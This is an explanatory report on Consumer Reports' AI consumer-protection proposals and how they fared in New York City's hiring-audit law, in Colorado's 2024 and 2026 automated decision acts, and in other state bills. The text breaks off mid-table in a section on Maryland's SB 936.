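# Consumer Reports' policy proposals on AI and consumer protection

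## What Consumer Reports proposed in 2024, and why

Consumer Reports (CR) is an American nonprofit, founded in 1936, that tests and rates products and lobbies for consumer protection. It has about 6 million members. In March 2024 it published *Consumer Protection Policies for the AI Era*, a set of positions on artificial intelligence by Grace Gedye, its policy analyst for AI, and Justin Brookman, its director of technology policy. Much of it concerns software the public doesn't see, such as programs that filter résumés, screen tenants, set insurance premiums or pick the patients who get extra care. In a summary titled *CR Publishes Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations*, CR argued that Congress and the states would have to pass new protections, although existing credit, civil rights and consumer protection laws already cover many of the harms.

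Gedye and Brookman belong to a team of advocates who work alongside CR's journalists and product testers. In their October 2025 slides, *Safeguards to Ensure that Artificial Intelligence is a Net Benefit to Consumers*, Gedye and Scherer say that at the state level the team testifies, writes letters of support, mobilizes members and coordinates civil society groups. Gedye also served on the task force that Colorado set up to recommend changes to its AI law, as Brookman (2025) noted in testimony to the US Senate.

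### How a product tester came to AI policy

Anyone can buy a washing machine or a blender and test it without the maker's approval, but software makers have more control over who tests their products. Gedye drew this contrast for members of the New York State Assembly in Consumer Reports' *Ensuring consumer protection & safety relating to the use of artificial intelligence* (2024). Her example was Facebook, which shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying the advertisements its users see. A company can also use its terms of service to forbid users to share information about their accounts with researchers. It is also unclear whether a company could win a claim that an outside auditor had broken anti-hacking laws such as the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

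CR had taken up these obstacles two years earlier, in October 2022, when its analyst Nandita Sampath published a paper on the legal barriers to auditing algorithms in the public interest. *Opening Black Boxes*, CR's summary of the paper, recommends safe harbors that would shield auditors from legal liability in certain cases. Sampath argued in the paper itself (Consumer Reports (2022)) that government must set the standards for testing, but that outside researchers can uncover some of the harm until the law requires independent audits.

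CR made broader proposals in June 2023, when it answered a request for public comment on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency. Schwartz and Brookman (2023), in *Comments of Consumer Reports*, argued that audits alone would do little. They wanted regulators to limit or ban the most dangerous uses of AI. They also wanted individuals to have the right to know that a company is using AI on them, learn why it produced a result, contest that result and, where possible, ask for a human decision-maker. They called it "wholly insufficient" to verify that a company had thought about the harms it might cause. They also doubted that regulators could keep up, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main national consumer protection agency, employed fewer people in 2023 than in 1979.

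### The recommendations

CR's proposals rely on a few terms. An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks, recommends or decides about people; statutes often use the term "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT). A consequential decision is one that greatly affects a person's life, such as a decision about a job, a home, a loan, insurance, medical care or schooling. An adverse decision is one that goes against the person. The developer makes the system and the deployer uses it. A landlord who buys a tenant-screening service is a deployer, and usually knows far less than the developer about how the system produces its scores.

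Suppose a woman applies for an apartment and the landlord consults such a score. Under the March 2024 recommendations, the landlord would have to tell her clearly that an algorithmic tool was helping to make the decision. The word "helping" extends this requirement to a landlord who reads the score and then makes up his own mind.

If he turns her down, he would owe her an explanation clear enough for her to tell whether the decision rested on inaccurate information. It should also include steps she can take to get a better result next time. An explanation that mentioned an eviction, rather than just a low score, would let her see that the screening company had confused her with somebody else. CR also proposed that companies not use a tool for consequential decisions if it is too complex for them to give specific, accurate, clear and actionable reasons.

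Spotting an error helps little if a person cannot get it fixed. The March summary contains no separate right to correct errors, though it includes only "key proposals" from a longer document. In its September 2024 testimony, Consumer Reports did call for people to have an opportunity to correct wrong personal information after the decision.

Other proposals do not depend on the applicant noticing anything. Developers would have to have their tools tested for bias and accuracy by an independent party, neither the developer nor the deployer, before release and regularly afterward. The tests would follow common standards, and regulators would supervise the auditors. Developers would also have to do their own impact assessments (documented reviews of a system's purpose, data, performance and risks) and change the product in response to the findings. Vetted public interest researchers would get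 access to the tools, which would address the problem in Sampath's paper. Whistleblowers would get protection and incentives, on the reasoning that insiders can expose problems that a company has no real incentive to disclose.

CR asked lawmakers to prohibit algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated decision system unlawfully treats a protected group worse or produces worse outcomes for it. Civil rights law already forbids much of this, so CR was partly asking lawmakers to clarify how existing laws apply to developers and deployers. The New York testimony went further and proposed a duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms and use them. Models that predict about equally well can reject different people, so a developer who builds several and compares their results by race or sex may find one that works about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Gedye's testimony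 describes such alternatives as often available. It asks companies to treat fairness as one measure of performance throughout development. Because measuring a racial gap requires data on race, it also asks lawmakers to clarify when companies may use such data to look for bias.

The privacy proposals start with data minimization, which would let a company collect, use, keep and share only the data it reasonably needs to provide the service the consumer requested, with a few other permitted uses. CR also wanted to stop companies from selling or sharing personal data that generative AI tools collect, and to ban remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in stores and other publicly accessible places, with limited exceptions. Other proposals, made in March or September, covered deepfakes, labels for AI-generated content and unsupported marketing claims.

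To strengthen enforcement, CR asked for more funding for the FTC and state regulators. It also asked for a private right of action, which lets harmed people sue under a law instead of waiting for a public authority to act. The reason, according to the summary, is that regulators and state attorneys general have "nowhere near the capacity" to enforce laws against algorithmic bias.

### The precedent in credit law

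The explanation rule has a model in American law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a lender that refuses credit, closes an account or worsens its terms to give the customer specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender may not simply say that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score. The regulation's official interpretations require a lender that relies on a scoring system to name the factors the system actually scored, even when a factor's connection to creditworthiness is unclear, as with "age of automobile." Congress intended the requirement to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to let applicants improve their credit or correct a mistake.

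In June 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, applied these rules to machine learning. According to its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), lenders have the same duty whatever technology they use, and not understanding their own model is no defense. A lender therefore may not use a complex algorithm if it then cannot give specific and accurate reasons. CR's proposed bar on unexplainable tools would extend the same rule from credit to jobs, housing, insurance and other areas.

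CR also asked that rejected applicants get steps they can act on. This goes beyond the official interpretations, which do not oblige a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. In August 2024, Consumer Reports (2024) told the US Treasury that people who do not understand a refusal cannot change their behavior to qualify later and have little information to use in an appeal. Gedye also testified that the notices lenders send under ECOA are often insufficient in practice.

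The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The bureau wrote in its Federal Register notice (2025) that it now wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its own enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final." A year later, the library of the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a legal advocacy group, still listed the circular as withdrawn.

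NCLC (2025) pointed out that withdrawing the circular left the statute, Regulation B and the official interpretations unchanged, and that the bureau did not criticize any particular document's reasoning. A lender must therefore still give accurate and specific reasons. But the regulator no longer expressly states that this requirement rules out some models, so a consumer who wants to rely on that conclusion has to persuade a court to infer it from the regulation.

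The duty to look for less discriminatory algorithms has lost more legal support. In June 2024, CR and another advocacy group asked the CFPB to tell lenders that they must reduce the discriminatory impact of their algorithms, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Groups Call on CFPB to Protect Consumers from Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024). But a final CFPB rule of April 2026, effective July 21, removes the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. That test covered disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on a protected group. Without it, a lender has much less legal reason to look for a model with a smaller gap, and CR's proposed duty would need its own statute. None of the three major changes NCLC lists in the rule concerns the notices of reasons.

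### The objection from accuracy

A ban on unexplainable tools may exclude the most accurate ones. If nobody can explain the results of the model that best predicts repayment, a lender that gives it up will reject some people who would have repaid and accept others who will not. Neither CR's summary nor the New York testimony estimates this loss.

How much accuracy is lost because of the bar depends partly on how well a company can explain a complex model after the fact. Some methods estimate which inputs moved a particular score. The CFPB observed in a note to its circular that these methods only approximate the model, and that a lender must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models. Under both the circular and CR's wording, then, a company could keep a very complex model if it could show that the reasons it gave were the real ones. The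 lost accuracy is the difference between the most accurate tool that passes this check and the most accurate tool that fails it.

In hiring, that difference may be small. Gedye and Scherer cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the view that AI has improved rapidly at recognizing faces and generating text but not at predicting social outcomes, such as who will do well in a job. Recruiters often disagree about the best candidate, so a program has no firm target to learn. If that is right, an employer loses little by insisting on a tool it can explain. In one of CR's stock examples, an interview program scored a reporter 6 out of 9 for English competency after she answered every question in German. Such cases are good reason to doubt vendors' claims, but they don't show that an explainable program would have done better.

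Credit is a harder case, because lenders have many clear records of repayment from which a complex model can learn. Medicine is harder still. A patient might reasonably prefer a more accurate tool to a better-explained one, and the bar as CR summarized it makes no exception for that choice. But a model that is accurate on average can still be wrong about a person whose file contains a stranger's debt, and an explanation exposes that kind of error. The objection seems to me more a reason to set the rule field by field, with measurements of what each field would lose, than to drop it.

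### What people told CR they wanted

In May 2024, two months after publishing these ideas, Consumer Reports surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,022 American adults about some of them. It asked respondents to imagine that an AI program or algorithm had determined whether they would get a job interview. 83% would want to know specifically what information the program had used, and if some of it was incorrect, 91% would want a way to correct it. When asked about a program with a role in the interview process itself, 45% said they would be "very uncomfortable" and 17% said they would be somewhat or very comfortable. For loan decisions and tenant screening, 39% were very uncomfortable.

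The two large majorities are good evidence that people value the rights to an explanation and to correction, at least in hiring. They are weaker evidence for any particular law, because the questions included no trade-offs, such as a slower decision or a less accurate tool, and few people would turn down a chance to fix a mistake about themselves with no downside. The answers also do not show how many people would read an explanation.

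### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 offers evidence of how employers act under two of the mechanisms CR favors, disclosure and independent testing. The city council passed the law in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools every year for race and gender bias. They must also publish the results on their websites and notify applicants. The law doesn't limit how much bias an audit may find. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, and that employers would choose better tools.

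Researchers at Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and CR tested how this worked and published the results as *Null Compliance* (2024). In October and November 2023, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that had jobs open in the city. Many searches failed even after the students had clicked through 17 or more pages. The documents they found were in footers, menus, FAQ pages and downloadable files.

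These numbers do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define that narrowly. The tool's output must be the sole factor, outweigh every other factor, or override conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer that claims to give the score the same weight as two other considerations is exempt, and outsiders cannot check the claim. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The study's title refers to this situation, in which a missing audit could mean a violation, an exemption or no automated tool at all. Gedye and Scherer overstate the result when they write in their slides that the study showed companies "have almost totally ignored" the law.

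The published audits looked suspiciously good. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in American employment law. Only nine of the 386 published ratios fell below 0.8. But in a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry told interviewers that many tools on the market fall short, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to post it. Publishing a bad audit gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination. The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but hiding them would produce this pattern.

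The study was limited because its sample leaned toward employers that recruit Cornell graduates, the law was only a few months old, and the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that judged the responsible city department's enforcement of the law "ineffective" and faulted its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Job seekers cannot enforce the law themselves because it gives them no private right of action.

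CR set out its lessons in *New Research*, published in February 2024, a month before the recommendations. CR concluded that a law should cover a tool based on what it does, such as ranking applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give it. It also concluded that companies should upload their audits to a central database in a consistent format, and that a law that works by informing consumers can require more work from them than they will do. The March wording avoids the gap that New York left open because it covers a tool even if it only helps make a decision.

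### The position sheet of August 2025

CR restated its position in August 2025 in a short sheet, *Erroneous and Unfair AI Decision Systems*, after Colorado had enacted a law with several of the same rights. The sheet adds a right to appeal, which CR was already advocating in 2024 but which is not in the March summary. CR asks for less on testing and enforcement in the sheet than in the summary.

| | March 2024 summary | September 2024 testimony | August 2025 sheet |
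|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Independent, before and after release | Independent, before and after release | By companies, before and after release; no outside tester specified |
| Correcting errors | Explanation must reveal wrong data; no separate right | Yes | Yes |
| Appeal | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Researcher access | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Enforcement | Private right of action, plus more money for regulators | No proposal on private suits | Private right of action, or well-funded state enforcement |

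A bill that let developers test their own products, or one that left enforcement entirely to a well-funded state office, would satisfy the 2025 sheet but not the 2024 recommendations. CR did not explain either difference in the sheet, which is short and leaves out a lot. Two months later, Gedye and Scherer still told legislators to look for strong enforcement, "preferably through a private right of action."

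## Colorado's AI law, from the 2024 act to its 2026 replacement

In May 2024, two months after CR published its recommendations, Colorado enacted Senate Bill 24-205, which CR called the first comprehensive AI bias law in the country. It never took effect. The legislature postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. The new act keeps the rights people have after a refusal, though it weakens some of them. It drops most of the steps companies would have had to take beforehand to find and prevent discrimination.

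### What the 2024 act required

The 2024 act applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill* lists these as decisions about jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education, essential government services and legal services. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.

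Developers had to tell deployers and the state attorney general about those risks and publish basic information on their websites. Deployers, who had more duties, had to adopt a risk management policy, complete an impact assessment before using a system and, in some cases, review the system's performance every year, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). The act also contained an exemption for small businesses.

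Before using such a system on people, deployers had to tell them the system's purpose, the nature of the decision and their right to opt out of profiling (the automated evaluation of personal data). After an adverse decision, deployers had to give them the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data and an appeal to a human. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

### CR's support and its complaints

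Consumer Reports praised Governor Jared Polis for signing the bill, and Gedye called it a "sorely needed floor of protections." In the same statement, CR asked the legislature to close several loopholes before the law took effect. The act exempted AI that performed a "narrow procedural task" but did not define the term, so a company might claim that the exemption covered screening out résumés or scoring college applicants. CR also objected that a company could decide for itself to withhold evidence of discrimination as a trade secret, and wanted stronger enforcement.

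Unions and other advocacy groups had wanted similar rules for years, so the overlap between CR's March recommendations and the act doesn't show that the recommendations influenced it. In a joint statement with Consumer Reports, Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology credited the bill's sponsors with taking stakeholders' input seriously. That is some evidence that the sponsors listened to advocates as a group, but not that any particular clause came from CR.

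After the signing, CR could influence the act more directly because Gedye sat on the task force that advised the legislature on revising it. In late 2024, CR and twelve other groups, including the Colorado AFL-CIO and the ACLU of Colorado, signed a letter asking lawmakers to keep the act's broad coverage, notices, impact assessments, explanations and human appeals, along with the attorney general's power to write rules. The Consumer Federation of America published the letter, which links to CR's recommendations.

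The signers also wanted a ban on selling or using discriminatory systems, and explanations that people could act on. Companies would have to test whether a system was valid, meaning it measured what it was supposed to measure, and whether it discriminated. Consumers and local district attorneys could go to court. The signers criticized the act's affirmative defenses, which gave companies ways to avoid liability, and its rebuttable presumptions, which made a court assume that a company had complied unless someone proved otherwise.

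### The case against the act

Polis himself complained when he signed the act that it created a "complex compliance regime," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Technology companies said the detailed disclosures it required about discrimination risks would force AI developers to leave the state. According to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026), some companies and educational institutions also warned that unlimited appeals would take up most of their staff, and businesses disagreed about who should pay when a developer's tool discriminates while a deployer is using it.

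Critics blamed the law for the decision of Palantir, a large data analysis company, to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami in early 2026. The Sum & Substance reported this accusation but gave no evidence that the law caused the move.

Advocates answered mainly by arguing about who should bear the risk. Gedye said consumers should not be "guinea pigs" for technology companies. The coalition argued in its letter that companies were already using these systems on people, often without their knowledge, despite ample evidence that many were biased or flawed. Neither argument addresses the volume of appeals, which seems the most serious practical objection. A large employer rejects nearly everyone who applies, and under the 2024 act each of those people might have asked for human review. Nobody could count the appeals, since the law never took effect. But fixing a wrong record is usually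 much cheaper than reconsidering a decision, and a legislature could limit the right to appeal while leaving the right to correct a record intact.

### From failed amendments to a new bill

Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, the main sponsor of the 2024 act, oversaw the task force's work and introduced a revision in the regular session of 2025. He dropped it when few participants supported it. Polis then called a special session for August 2025 because the act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Two competing bills failed in that session, largely over a proposal to make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, which would have let a victim collect the full damages from either company. Legislators instead postponed the start date to June 30, 2026.

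In October 2025 Polis convened a second group, the AI Policy Work Group, with members from business, technology companies, hospitals, school districts and consumer advocacy. It met behind closed doors and announced a unanimous framework in March 2026. Representative Brianna Titone, another sponsor of the 2024 act, told The Colorado Sun (2026) that the members' yes votes came with "many caveats". Neither that report nor the one in The Sum & Substance names CR as a member, so the unanimous vote does not show that CR agreed. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the framework replaced the earlier act's bias audits and detailed mitigation plans with notices.

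Lawmakers introduced the resulting bill on May 1, 2026. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The act gives companies 60 days to fix a violation, down from 90 in the framework. The framework also left contracts between developers and deployers unchanged, but the act voids clauses that protect a company from the cost of its own discriminatory use of a tool.

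### What the 2026 act kept and dropped

As enacted, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated decision-making technology rather than AI. The term covers almost any computation on personal data that helps someone make a decision about a person, including older scoring software. The duties apply only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. An employer could not avoid these duties by giving other factors equal weight, although it can avoid New York City's hiring law that way.

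| | CR's published demands | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for coverage | Tool helps make a consequential decision | AI makes the decision or is a substantial factor | Output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
| Notice | Clear disclosure that a tool is helping | Before use, with purpose and opt-out information | Before use; a prominent public notice or link is enough |
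| Explanation | Specific enough to reveal wrong data, with steps to improve | Principal reasons and type of data | Within 30 days, the decision and the tool's role in it; data categories and sources on request |
| Correction | Wrong personal data | Wrong personal data | Wrong personal data, but not scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | Appeal to a human | Appeal to a human | Review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
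| Impact assessment | Developer assessments plus independent testing | Deployer assessments and a risk management policy | None |
| Duty on discrimination | Ban, plus a search for less discriminatory tools | Reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Enforcement | Private suits and better-funded regulators | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
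| Defenses and time to cure | Fewer defenses for companies | Affirmative defenses and presumptions of compliance | 60 days to cure until 2030, except for knowing or repeated violations |

The loss of the impact assessment matters most for people who never suspect that anything went wrong. A rejected applicant sees only her own case, so she cannot tell whether a tool rejects one group more often than another. The 2024 act required the deployer to look for that pattern, but under the 2026 act someone has to suspect it and bring a case under existing discrimination law. A court would then divide the fault between developer and deployer according to each one's part in the violation.

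The explanation requirements also got weaker. Colorado Senate Democrats' statement on the Senate's approval of the bill, *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), argued that people deserve to know "what criteria went into that decision." The act requires a description of the tool's role and, if the person asks, the kinds and sources of data behind the output, but it does not require the deployer to name the factor that counted against them.

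The new act answers one of CR's complaints from 2024. A "narrow procedural task" now falls outside the law only if it generates no prediction or inference about a person and doesn't materially influence the decision, so a résumé screener that ranks applicants should not qualify for the exemption. Companies can still withhold trade secrets, though a deployer must tell the consumer when it does so. Enforcement is still far from what CR wanted. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the act's first fiscal year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time position. That sum seems unlikely to count as the well-funded state enforcement that CR's 2025 position sheet accepts.

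The new act is broader than the 2024 act in some ways and narrower in others. It has no exemption for small organizations, and it also applies to nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). But it no longer covers legal services, and it exempts much of insurance and health care, though it lists both as covered fields. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Health care providers and plans covered by HIPAA, the federal privacy law, are exempt from most duties, except in employment decisions and some decisions about financial assistance for patients.

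### A renter with someone else's eviction record

When the 2024 bill passed, Gedye said its "real measure" would be whether consumers could easily use their new rights. Suppose the landlord in the earlier example rejects the woman's apartment application because of a low score based on another person's eviction record. The three sets of rules in the table would give her different amounts of help, though other laws, such as the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, may also help her.

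Under CR's proposals, the explanation would show her the eviction. She could then correct the record, appeal to a human and, if the landlord refused to cooperate, sue him. Independent accuracy testing might also have exposed a tool that often matched records to the wrong people, although no test would catch every mix-up.

The 2024 act would have given her nearly the same help up to the point of a lawsuit. If the score had been a substantial factor in the rejection, the landlord would have had to give her the principal reasons for it. An eviction would surely have been one, though he might have tried to give only "low screening score." She could then have corrected the record and appealed. The duty to prevent discrimination would probably not have helped her, because confusing two people is discrimination only if such errors unlawfully disadvantage a protected group. If the landlord had ignored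 her, she would have had to rely on the attorney general.

The 2026 act requires the applicant to do more herself. The landlord can give the advance notice through a link near the application form. Within 30 days of rejecting her, he must describe the decision and the score's role in plain language, but he need not mention the eviction. To find it, she must ask about the data behind the score and then follow his instructions for requesting her own data. She can then have the eviction corrected, because it is a factual error. But the act exempts scores from correction, and it doesn't require anyone to calculate a new one from the corrected file.

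Her chance of getting the apartment therefore depends on human review. Under the act, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, and consider the available relevant primary evidence rather than default to the score. A reviewer who did this should notice that the eviction belonged to another person. But the landlord has to provide a review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable, and he doesn't have to hold the apartment while she asks for one. If he violates the act, the attorney general must usually give him 60 days to fix the violation before suing, and by then he may have rented the apartment to someone else.

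### The attorney general's rules

Regulations could shorten her search. The act requires the attorney general, Phil Weiser, to adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by January 1, 2027. His office filed a first draft on August 11, 2026, and set a public hearing for October 26, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026). It issued an interim draft on October 6.

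Under the interim draft, the landlord would have to name the sources of her data, such as a particular court or data broker. If other companies held the data, he would have 15 days to list them and explain how she could exercise her rights with each. She could also demand the score itself. Crenshaw (2026) opposed these provisions, among others, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. He argued that companies with many vendors may be unable to trace every source, and that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. He proposed that companies disclose only categories of sources, such as "public records."

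That answer would be of little use to the renter, who needs to know which records to check. Crenshaw's reading of the statute is also doubtful. He argues that the act would not ask for "categories" if companies had to name every source, but the categories in the text are categories of personal data, and the text lists sources separately. His argument against the draft's presumption that a deployer knows where its vendors got their data is better, because the act requires the deployer to pass on this information only to the extent that the developer supplies it.

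The Chamber also opposed the draft's presumption that a tool materially influenced a decision if its output concerns the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output and the decision is consistent with it. Crenshaw objected that this would apply even when a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion independently. But the company can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the reviewer examined substantial other information. Outsiders rarely know how much weight a decision-maker gave a score, so it makes sense to ask the company for the evidence.

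Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups from technology, banking and other industries complained at the October hearing about possible conflicts with existing laws and the short time to comply. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. Weiser's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Kara Williams of EPIC, a privacy organization, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. EPIC submitted written comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay.

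### The xAI lawsuit and the FTC's objection

A federal lawsuit may delay enforcement well past January. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Weiser on April 9, 2026, over the 2024 act. xAI (2026) argued that the act violated the First Amendment by forcing developers to adopt the state's views on controversial subjects. It objected in particular to an exception for unequal treatment meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. It argued that companies would adjust their systems by race and sex to avoid liability for disparities, and that doing so would be discriminatory.

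The replacement act contains neither the duty of care nor the diversity exception, so both plaintiffs would need a different argument against it. On April 27 the court granted the parties' request to pause enforcement, and it extended the pause to any replacement enacted in the same legislative session. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), bars Weiser from even starting an investigation of violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the final rules are adopted to make that request. Davis Wright Tremaine had expected the request by June 11, but the docket showed none as of November 16.

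If Weiser adopts the rules on the last permitted day, xAI can wait until January 29, 2027, and the court will then need time to decide. A landlord who breaks the law in the meantime may never face a state penalty. It's less clear whether the pause protects every company. The order's wording is general, and Bloomberg Government read it as covering all companies, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the act against xAI.

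The FTC has also objected to the new act. On July 1, 2026, it proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. As Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, the proposal cites the 2024 act as an example of states making companies build ideological bias into their models, although Colorado had already repealed that act. The FTC adds that the new version "poses many of the same concerns" and that federal law may preempt (displace) it. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC's theory is that the liability provisions pressure developers to alter their models' outputs, and that altering them could violate the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

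One weakness of the theory is that the provisions in question mostly confirm that Colorado's existing discrimination laws apply when a company uses software to make decisions. If these provisions create unlawful pressure, so would the older laws whenever a landlord or employer relied on an algorithm. The FTC took comments on the proposal until July 31. A policy statement cannot strike down a state law by itself, and Arnold & Porter advised companies to expect the Colorado act to apply to them from January 1, 2027.

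## Bills in other states, model legislation and federal preemption

Colorado's 2024 act grew out of a Connecticut bill, and lawmakers in other states borrowed from both. Gedye and Scherer counted 18 bills in 2025 that took similar approaches to bias and transparency in automated decision systems. They attributed the similarity largely to legislators working together across state lines and copying one another. No governor had signed any of the 18 by October 2025. Fortune (2024) reported that only one of seven bills against AI discrimination, Colorado's, had passed by late May 2024.

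CR does not appear to have drafted any of these bills. It mostly asked for changes to bills that other people had written.

### The lawmakers' group

James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, told Pluribus News in May 2023 that he planned to bring together legislators interested in AI. More than 60 legislators began meeting that September. By October 2024 the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group included over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), the think tank that convened it. Maroney chaired its bipartisan steering committee. Other members included Robert Rodriguez, the main sponsor of Colorado's act, and Katie Fry Hester, who later sponsored Maryland's bill. Some sessions were open to outside experts, and others only to lawmakers and their staff.

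In December 2024, members of the group announced in IAPP's *Open letter* (2024) that they would release draft model bills for the 2025 sessions and take comments on them. They added that some members had written a model bill that the others did not endorse. In January 2025, the group held a hearing on a new Connecticut draft, a Texas bill and a framework for other states. The Consumer Federation of America reported that most of the invited witnesses represented industry, although CR and four other organizations testified about loopholes.

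The Future of Privacy Forum gets over 90% of its money from the private sector. It said it only facilitated the discussions and that lawmakers set the agenda. It withdrew in February 2025, after opponents of state AI laws accused it of partisanship and of importing European-style regulation. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that a technology policy center at Princeton University took over.

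Copying other states' bills makes sense for legislators, who have little time to write technical law from scratch. It also helps companies, because similar laws are easier to follow than conflicting ones. But copying can reproduce a bill's weak points. Maryland's 2025 bill exempted a "narrow procedural task" without defining the term, as Colorado's 2024 act did. It also included the diversity exception that xAI later challenged in its lawsuit against Colorado.

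### The Politico article

In April 2024, while several of these bills were moving forward, Gedye published *Are These States About to Make a Big Mistake on AI?* in Politico with Scherer, who works on workers' rights at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). They wrote that related bills in at least ten states seemed to offer a solid foundation of transparency and bias testing, but all contained loopholes that would let companies avoid accountability.

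They asked legislators for four changes. The law should cover any AI program that could alter the outcome of an important decision. Companies should tell people how a system works before using it on them. After a refusal, companies should explain how and why the AI reached its result, and they should not be allowed to rely on systems nobody can interpret. People should be able to sue or, "at a minimum," enforcement agencies should have enough resources to act vigorously and impose stiff fines. Gedye was therefore willing to accept well-funded public enforcement in 2024, a year before CR's position sheet offered it as an alternative to private suits.

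In *Tech Talk* (2024), a Center for Democracy & Technology podcast recorded with Gedye the following month, Scherer said he thought the loopholes arose because the fastest-moving bills had been written without public interest groups. As a result, he said, labor and consumer advocates had to respond to proposals that came mainly from industry. Gedye said advocates could improve a bill only so much when it was a couple of weeks from passing. With more than 400 AI bills in the states that year, she concentrated on those that might set a precedent.

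Maroney rejected the accusation that he was promoting bills written by industry. As Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues reported in *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* (2024), he pointed out that the Consumer Technology Association had bought advertisements against the legislation. He said he had worked with companies, academics and civil society. But one trade group's opposition does not rule out that other companies influenced the text. In California, the software company Workday endorsed a similar bill after legislators removed a provision that let citizens sue.

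### Maryland's SB 936

Hester and two other senators introduced *Senate Bill 936* in the Maryland General Assembly in January 2025. The bill would have imposed much the same duties as Colorado's 2024 act, including reasonable care, impact assessments, explanations, corrections and human appeals.

In the Maryland General Assembly's *Testimony in Support of SB936* (2025), Hester said her bill most closely followed one in Virginia. She also said its loopholes would let industry avoid large parts of it, and asked the committee to consider the advocacy groups' amendments.

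CR opposed the Virginia bill unless lawmakers amended it. In *HB 2094 oppose unless ammended* (2025), CR objected that companies could decide for themselves that a tool was not the "principal basis" for a decision, and would then owe no disclosures that might help an enforcer prove them wrong. Virginia's legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. In Maryland, where the bill's sponsor also wanted changes, CR supported the bill with amendments.

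Gedye explained six of the amendments in Consumer Reports' *SB 936* (2025), a letter to the Senate Finance Committee. Hester presented the amendments herself, so the letter shows that CR supported them but not that it wrote them.

| SB 936 as introduced | CR's objection | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
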